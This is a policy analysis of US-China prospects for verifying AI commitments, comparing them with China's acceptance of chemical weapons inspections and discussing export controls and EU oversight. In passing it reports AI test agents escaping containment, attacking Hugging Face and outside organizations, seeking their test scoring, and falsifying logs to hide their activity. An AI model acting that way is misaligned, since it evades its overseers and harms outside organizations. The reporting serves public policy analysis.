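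On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

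China's account of the meeting was vaguer. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Chinese Foreign Ministry didn't mention specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military understanding into a written statement after the talks. Bessent may have reported the understanding accurately, but China has not publicly committed to his wording.

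| Arrangement | What it commits the two governments to | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (May and September) | Talking about risks and benefits | Whether the talks take place |
| Incident channel (September) | Warning each other of AI incidents | Only incidents that it notices itself |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected by Bessent in November) | Sharing ways to evaluate models before release | What it receives, but not what the other side holds back |
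| Human control (19 November) | Keeping people involved in major military decisions, by the American account | Almost nothing |

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. In early December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

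Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thought a dispute inside Trump's cabinet had left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 within days, at the G20 summit in Miami. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a Korea Times article on the run-up to the meeting, did not mention any plan to verify AI commitments.

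The choice of officials also makes inspections an unlikely subject for now. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles the CWC, did not lead China's side at the 2024 Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the AI dialogue partly as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, much as it had used climate talks. Trade negotiators lead the 2026 talks, though arms control officials, who know the most in Beijing about foreign inspections, may attend.

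### Could either side catch a broken promise?

The incident channel comes closest to something each country could check. Suppose an AI agent in a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital network in Ohio. For a warning to reach Washington, the laboratory must notice and tell the Chinese government, and officials must decide that the incident is serious enough to report. If any of these steps failed, the hospital might still detect the intrusion, and American investigators might trace it to China. They could then ask why no warning had come.

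If an AI agent never left a Chinese company's own network, the United States would probably never learn of it, and China would probably never learn of one that stayed inside an American company's network. Even the developer may not know everything. VOA reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, an advisory firm, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to employ technical staff to run the system and agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

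Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, gives similar advice. He wants mandatory incident reporting, a common definition of an AI accident and an agreed list of incidents to report. The CWC's schedules give chemical plants an agreed list of chemicals to report, but AI companies in the two countries have no agreed equivalent.

The promise about military decisions is much harder to check. From outside, a missile that a computer launched on its own looks the same as one that an officer approved. Inspectors would need records from inside the command system and could not be sure the records were complete. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is involved, but may be exercising little judgment.

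TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Both statements may still be useful if they encourage commanders to write stricter orders, but China's support for them is weak evidence of whether it would admit inspectors. Such pledges also suit Beijing's preference for declaring principles.

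The two armed forces can discuss dangerous encounters at sea more easily than AI in command posts, because both crews in a near collision have radar tracks and witnesses, while only the side using the AI has the evidence. Their working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and they are trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents.

Exchanging test methods involves the least risk, since each laboratory could try the other's methods on its own models without sharing the results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical risks and postponing limits on model releases until the two sides have built some trust. If Chinese and American engineers used the same tests, a later agreement would have a common measure of what a model can do.

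Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two governments' talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. This would bring the two countries closer to shared rules, and so to the problem of checking compliance.

### How Beijing answered calls for a slowdown

A limit on the pace of AI development would give inspectors something definite to check, but Chinese officials and experts have shown no interest in one. After Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

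Poe Zhao reads the ministry's reply as an attack on Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down. That seems fair, because the question to the spokesman included Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. Amodei had paired his call with measures to preserve the American lead, which gave Beijing an easy reason to object without saying what it would accept.

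Later comments by senior Chinese experts were closer to outright rejection. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. By then both Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said their companies had slowed some internal work, so the speakers knew the proposal was serious.

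Gao did leave room for restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei has since proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help, so both men worry about some of the same systems. But Gao's restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit on training runs, because inspectors would have to judge what a model could do. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who chaired the session, warned that even the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross a limit.

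These experts don't decide policy, and Gao, who runs a large AI laboratory in Shenzhen, has reason to oppose restrictions on his field. Still, their views fit the government's plans to spread AI through the economy. They are good evidence that China would currently refuse a general slowdown, but weaker evidence about inspections, since a government could oppose a slowdown and still agree to declare its largest training runs.

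### Why Washington also resists

American leaders have rejected international limits on AI at least as firmly. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. An inspection treaty would be hard to reconcile with that statement. But in a Fox News interview the same week, he said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. He has not explained what those rules would be, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

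David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and was formerly the White House's lead official on it, told Fox News in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that no one could verify whether it kept an AI commitment. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, contrasting AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War.

Sacks is right about hidden training runs, but his claim is too broad for declared sites, where some checks would already work. The tools for stronger checks are still at the pilot stage, and a government that thinks verification is impossible has little reason to pay to finish them.

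The chemical record is also some evidence against Sacks's view. American officials eventually accepted China's account of its past weapons work, although this took more than a decade and the programme had already ended.

The United States has no settled way of checking its own developers either. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, mainly to test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government's main testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but can't stop any of them from releasing a model. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

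On paper, Chinese regulators therefore have more power over a company that runs a public chatbot than CAISI has over an American company. American officials may still know more about the most capable models. Since April 2024, staff at the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Chinese inspectors could not expect to see those results, nor could American inspectors expect to see the PLA's.

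American policy could change. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects relations with China to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets in January. Even if that Congress favoured strict limits at home, it might distrust any Chinese promise to match them.

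The published accounts of the 2026 talks mention no American request for inspections and no Chinese refusal. If nobody has asked, China would be expected to say nothing about inspections whether or not it was willing to admit AI inspectors. The record of these talks therefore shows how little the two governments have tried to agree on, but not whether China would accept inspections if the United States opened its own data centres on the same terms.

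## Which of the conditions could be recreated for AI?

Governments could recreate parts of all four conditions for AI, but none as fully as China had them in 1997. The lack of a stockpile is the easiest to recreate, because countries can still ban dangerous abilities that no AI model has yet. Leverage is the hardest, because it would mean giving China the right to inspect American laboratories. None of the four would matter much unless the United States accepted the same rules at the same time, so American participation is a fifth condition.

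### Banning abilities that no model has

China had no stockpile to destroy when it joined the CWC. It would be in a similar position if an AI agreement banned only abilities that no model had yet reached. The United States and China would have to agree on a list of these abilities, and their technical agencies would have to work out how to recognize each one.

Likely candidates for a ban are AI systems that can design and train their own successors without human help and systems that can invent a new biological weapon. It is too late to include hacking, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, and a ban on that ability would force developers to give up models they already have. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of technology, made a similar distinction, saying that today's risks are mostly in cybersecurity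 and that biological weapons could become a problem later, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

China has accepted bans on weapons that few or no countries had. In 1983 it joined the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, where nobody had stationed any. In 1998 it accepted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, before such lasers were standard equipment in any army. Neither agreement provides for inspections of military sites. The Antarctic Treaty, which China also joined in 1983, bans military bases and lets observers from other countries that do research in Antarctica inspect any station, but those stations contain little that the PLA would want to hide.

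There are also recent signs of interest in Beijing. The state-media post that set out conditions for talks before the September summit called for both countries to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also raised the idea of joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, recommends starting with a narrow definition of such threats and widening it later. The post doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but many observers took it as a statement of China's terms.

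Like a high ceiling on training runs, such a ban would suit China because the United States is ahead, so it would reach the limit first and have to stop there.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. An AI agreement would therefore probably have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the size of training runs, even though that measure would match the danger only roughly.

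There is also little time to agree on an AI treaty. The largest known Chinese training runs are about one-fiftieth of a threshold of 10²⁷ operations. They would reach it in five to six years if they doubled in size every year, and in less than three if they quadrupled every year. The CWC came into force more than four years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty that took as long could come into force after developers had passed the threshold. American developers would probably pass it first, because they have far more computing power.

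Automated research is moving faster still. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is doubtful. If governments had agreed in February that no AI system may lead more than a tenth of a developer's research, no developer would have had to change anything that month. By August, Anthropic would have had to cut Claude's share by more than half.

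Negotiators would therefore have to draw the line well ahead of current models, because ratification takes years. Shih and colleagues treat verification research partly as preparation for more capable systems that may need stronger measures. Their paper has Chinese co-authors, which suggests that some experts in China share this view. This condition is the most likely of the four to be recreated, but it becomes less likely every year that governments wait.

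### Choosing a subject the army can do without

Nobody can make AI marginal to the PLA, but negotiators could choose a subject the PLA cares less about, or leave PLA sites out of the agreement.

The most suitable subject for AI inspections is probably loss of control, meaning AI agents that act against their developers' instructions and that people can't reliably stop. No army gains from agents that ignore orders. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party also has a selfish reason to care, since a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power. The Center thinks Beijing fears a rushed release by an American laboratory more than anything Chinese companies might do. Xi called for human control of AI in July, when he launched China's international AI organization.

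Without seeing a model's weights or training data, inspectors could check how a developer isolates its agents, which networks the agents can reach, and whether anyone reads the logs. A government could allow these inspections and still protect the secrets that determine which country has the better models.

But the two governments may not mean the same thing by loss of control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese sources define it in many ways. The subject also overlaps with military work, because armies want the same hacking skills that make an escaped agent dangerous. A laboratory training cyber agents for the PLA would need containment checks more than a chatbot company would, but it would be much less willing to accept them.

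The other approach is to inspect civilian sites only, as the IAEA does in China. For AI, Beijing would list the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and leave out those the army runs. Inspectors could count the chips at the listed sites and account for their computing time, but they could not tell whether the army had copied a company's model or was training its own elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on the size of the exemption. One military site with 10,000 H100 chips would be too slow for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but ten such sites working together could finish within a year. The agreement would therefore need to cap the combined computing power of all exempt sites. The United States would have to check compliance from outside, mainly with satellite images and estimates of electricity use, which could miss smaller buildings.

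Commercial data centres with military customers would cause more disputes. If one military contract were enough to exempt a building, a government could exempt any building by placing a contract there. If only the racks that the PLA uses were exempt, inspectors would be working a few metres from them. The United States would face the same choice with companies that supply the Pentagon.

China could probably accept an agreement limited to civilian sites and loss of control. Such an agreement would cover a large part of the danger of accidents, because companies train the strongest models and the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to companies. It would do almost nothing to reassure people who fear that the other country's military is secretly ahead. Many American senators have that fear, so the limits that make the agreement acceptable to China could also make it hard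 for the United States to ratify.

### What the United States could offer in chips

The ban on trading certain chemicals with non-members gave China a modest reason to join the CWC. The closest equivalents for AI are the advanced chips that American companies design and the cloud services that rent them out. Washington could offer China more access to both in return for accepting inspections.

American officials already attach checks to the chips that China may buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that officials would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but it is useful for training AI models. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, a company may ship at most half as much of a product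 to China and Macau as it ships to US customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and military use is still forbidden.

Chinese companies that could not import the chips they wanted could often rent them abroad. The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

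The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports.

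Suppose a data centre in Norway wants to rent 2,000 H200s to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shanghai. The rule goes by where the parent is based, and 2,000 chips is over the limit, so the supplier needs a licence. It would not need one for 700 chips. If the customer rented 700 chips at each of two sites that share workloads, the supplier would have to count all 1,400. The rule doesn't add up chips at sites that don't share workloads.

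The rule makes suppliers and data centres collect information that AI inspectors would also want. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers should obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier counts as knowing that the use is forbidden. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that reports on the chips.

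The American limit is much stricter than the thresholds in most treaty proposals. A developer with 750 H100s would need more than a century to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, and more than a year for one of 10²⁵. Washington is trying to keep computing power away from Chinese companies in general, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would require monitoring only the largest users.

### Do Chinese buyers still want the chips?

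Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while it built its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind, The Straits Times reported.

Other reporting suggests that Chinese companies want the chips and that Beijing is holding them back. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong because the government hasn't approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is more than half the number of advanced chips Epoch attributed to all of China. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow,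 with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

The Chinese government has let in small numbers of H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Their American licences are thought to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those must stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 each, according to CNA, which also cites a report that approvals could total fewer than 200,000. Officials reportedly want companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for running finished models.

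China's own chips are good enough to make this policy possible. DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei chips, according to Zhang Ying (2026) in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But the policy still has a drawback, because the H200 has abilities that Chinese chips can't match. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) connects the expected approvals to the changing balance between American export leverage and Beijing's wish to depend less on foreign chips.

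### Can a ban already in force serve as an offer?

Lifting a restriction can in principle serve as an incentive, because it is worth as much to the restricted country as a new benefit of the same size. The United States made this kind of offer on nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, and Beijing accepted the terms, though mainly to improve relations.

However, the chemical trade ban applied to every non-member and ended for any country that joined. American chip controls target China specifically, and no published rule sets out what Beijing could do to end them.

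A U.S. promise to lift chip export controls would also be hard to believe. The United States barred sales of the H200, then allowed them, and within a year tightened its rules on rented chips. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of other outlets' reports. The digest also reports that China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. Chinese leaders might see accepting inspections in return for chips as giving in to pressure, and they could expect Congress to reverse the deal.

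Washington has another reason to hesitate, because releasing the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong to China in return for inspections would make the agreement harder to check. Inspectors would immediately have much more computing power to account for, as the chips could together complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 48 days.

The refusal to import these chips is the best evidence of how much Beijing values the offer. The government is stopping its companies from buying useful hardware, even as prices triple, because it doesn't want to depend on the United States. It is therefore unlikely to admit foreign inspectors in order to buy more of the same hardware, although it might change its mind if the Chinese chip programme stalled.

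Renting chips to Chinese developers could work better than selling them. The November rule requires a licence but doesn't ban Chinese customers, so the United States could license large rentals in third countries on condition that the data centre lets outsiders monitor the work. Chinese developers could then use chips that they can't easily obtain at home, and no inspector would have to enter China. However, the monitoring would cover only the runs that developers chose to carry out abroad, and the United States could cut off the service at any time. The arrangement could still give engineers from both countries some experience of checking real training runs.

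The United States also could not make this offer alone for long. Its promise to lift restrictions would be worth less if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which also supply the chip industry, kept their own controls.

### Europe's conditions for selling AI models

The European Union already makes access to its market depend on checks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use its AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

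The procedure starts with written questions about how a company built its model and keeps it safe. If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 of the act lets the office evaluate the model itself and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also fine the company. For poor safety measures, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

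The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt developers from these duties, as Zhang explains to Chinese readers. The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

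The AI Office sent its first questions in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies that she did not name. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

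This is the closest existing counterpart to the trade rules of the CWC, because a Chinese developer that wants European customers has to answer to a foreign regulator. Chinese developers also have such customers to lose. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to a DeepSeek model, according to Zhang.

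But the EU has less leverage over Chinese developers than it appears to. Many of them publish their weights, so a European company can download and run a model even if its developer has not responded to EU regulators. A young laboratory with few paying customers in Europe could also ignore that market. The trade ban on thiodiglycol was easier to enforce because every new drum had to cross a border.

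Published weights, however, make some checks easier. By October the Commission's Joint Research Centre was testing Chinese models on its own servers without having negotiated special access with their developers, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cited Politico. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also testing several Chinese models, but it had needed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to give it access to the leading American ones. European officials can therefore study a published Chinese model's behavior without Beijing's permission, but only the developer can show them how it trained the model.

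About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by early August, but the only Chinese company Zhang found among them was the computer maker Lenovo. This is weak evidence of how Chinese companies will treat the AI Office, because the code covers labelling rather than safety tests, and a company can obey the law without signing. Zhang suggests that Chinese developers may also worry about Beijing's plans to restrict exports of their most advanced models.

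Those plans could soon force Beijing to decide whether to let a foreign regulator examine one of China's leading models. If the AI Office asked a Chinese developer for source code or training methods, sharing them would require a licence under the draft controls. Granting that licence would be better evidence about AI inspections than anything in the chemical record, because the regulator would be examining the technology itself.

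The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, not to models that a company keeps for itself or builds for the PLA. The EU also has no power to send inspectors to a data centre in China. The prospect of market access could plausibly lead Chinese companies to hand over documents and accept tests, but it is unlikely to lead the Chinese government to accept on-site inspections.

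### A claim on American laboratories

The CWC gave China the right to make demands of Japan. A comparable AI agreement would give it the right to make demands of the United States, where most of the strongest models are, and the events of July 2026 gave Beijing grounds to ask for that right.

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed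 the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back as far as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies paused training of new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The EU questioned the two companies partly because of these attacks.

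In both cases the developer found out late what its agents had done, which is a good argument for outside checks. China could reasonably say that such an agent might attack a Chinese hospital next, and that it can't rely on American companies to notice. In the post published before the September summit, state media similarly demanded that the United States investigate companies such as Anthropic and submit their methods of identifying dangerous behaviour to third-party audits.

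The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this demand. It points to state attorneys general investigating OpenAI and to an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models. This seems generous, since the audits don't begin until January 2028, the federal government keeps its arrangements for releasing new models secret, and Chinese officials have no way to check any of this.

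Beijing would gain far more from a right to send inspectors into OpenAI or Anthropic than from its claim on Japan, and Washington would refuse it for that reason. Japan's shells were decades old and held no secrets worth protecting, while American laboratories hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world. White House officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. Washington would also insist on equal access to Chinese laboratories, so China would have to give something in return, which it did not have to do with Japan. Equal access would still favour China, because Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, while American companies usually keep theirs private.

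China could get part of the benefit in a less threatening way. OpenAI let METR and another American research group, Redwood, investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish reports. An agreement could require such an investigation after every serious escape, by a team that both governments approve and that includes scientists from third countries. Helen Toner of CSET has said that one of the best ways to influence China is for Americans to show honestly what they are observing. The Center for American Progress proposed a simpler first step, a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack where Chinese officials could ask questions.

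Regular Chinese visits to American laboratories are very unlikely. The two countries have a fair chance of agreeing on a right to an independent investigation after an incident, especially if an American AI agent harms a Chinese target. The United States would gain the same right over Chinese agents. This right would be narrower than China's claim on Japan, and neither country could use it until an incident had occurred.

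### Both countries at once

American membership gave the CWC much of its value to China, and the treaty's start date in April 1997 forced both governments to decide in the same week. With AI, each government cites the other as its reason for not acting. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", while the state-media post called for the United States to go first.

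A treaty could remove this excuse with a clause that starts inspections in both countries on the same day, after both have ratified. But either country could then block inspections by not ratifying, as China and the United States can each block the nuclear test ban, which can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The CWC avoided this problem because it could take effect once any 65 countries had ratified it. An AI agreement couldn't do the same, because it would be of little use unless both leading countries joined.

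Washington has shown that it can restrain its own developers. In 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government exempts Chinese models with published weights from its release rules, so American models face tighter restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. If Washington published these rules, it could show Beijing that it restrains its own developers, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

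Part of the American AI industry would support an agreement, as chemical companies did in 1997. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it did not specify a method, and neither company has committed to a formal pause.

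Ratification would be difficult even with that support. The Senate approved the CWC with only seven votes more than the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. A president could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it, as happened to the Geneva talks on AI. China would have good reason to ask for a treaty, since a deal that only China kept would be worse for it than no deal.

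Trump's opposition to international rules makes an early American commitment unlikely, but a serious accident or a new administration could change that more quickly than anything could change the PLA's interest in AI. Such a change would also make the other conditions more likely, since a ban on future abilities, a right to investigate escapes and a relaxation of chip controls all require American agreement.

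| Condition | 1997 | 2026 | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared stockpile | China had closed its small weapons programme and had nothing to destroy | No model has some of the most dangerous abilities, but models can already hack outside systems | Good for a ban on future abilities if governments act within a few years |
| Marginal military role | The army seems to have had little use for gas | The PLA is testing AI in almost every branch | Fair for loss of control and civilian sites, but military work would go unchecked |
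| Export-market access | Members could not trade some chemicals with non-members | American chip controls offer China no way out, and the EU has begun to question Chinese developers | Poor for chips in return for visits, fair for tests of models sold in Europe |
| Leverage over Japan | Japan had to destroy the weapons it left in China and pay for the work | American agents have broken into outside systems, but China has no right to investigate | Poor for access to laboratories, fair for joint investigations after incidents |
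| Simultaneous US commitment | The US Senate approved the treaty the day before China ratified it | Each government says the other must move first | Poor under Trump, but a serious accident or a new president could change it |
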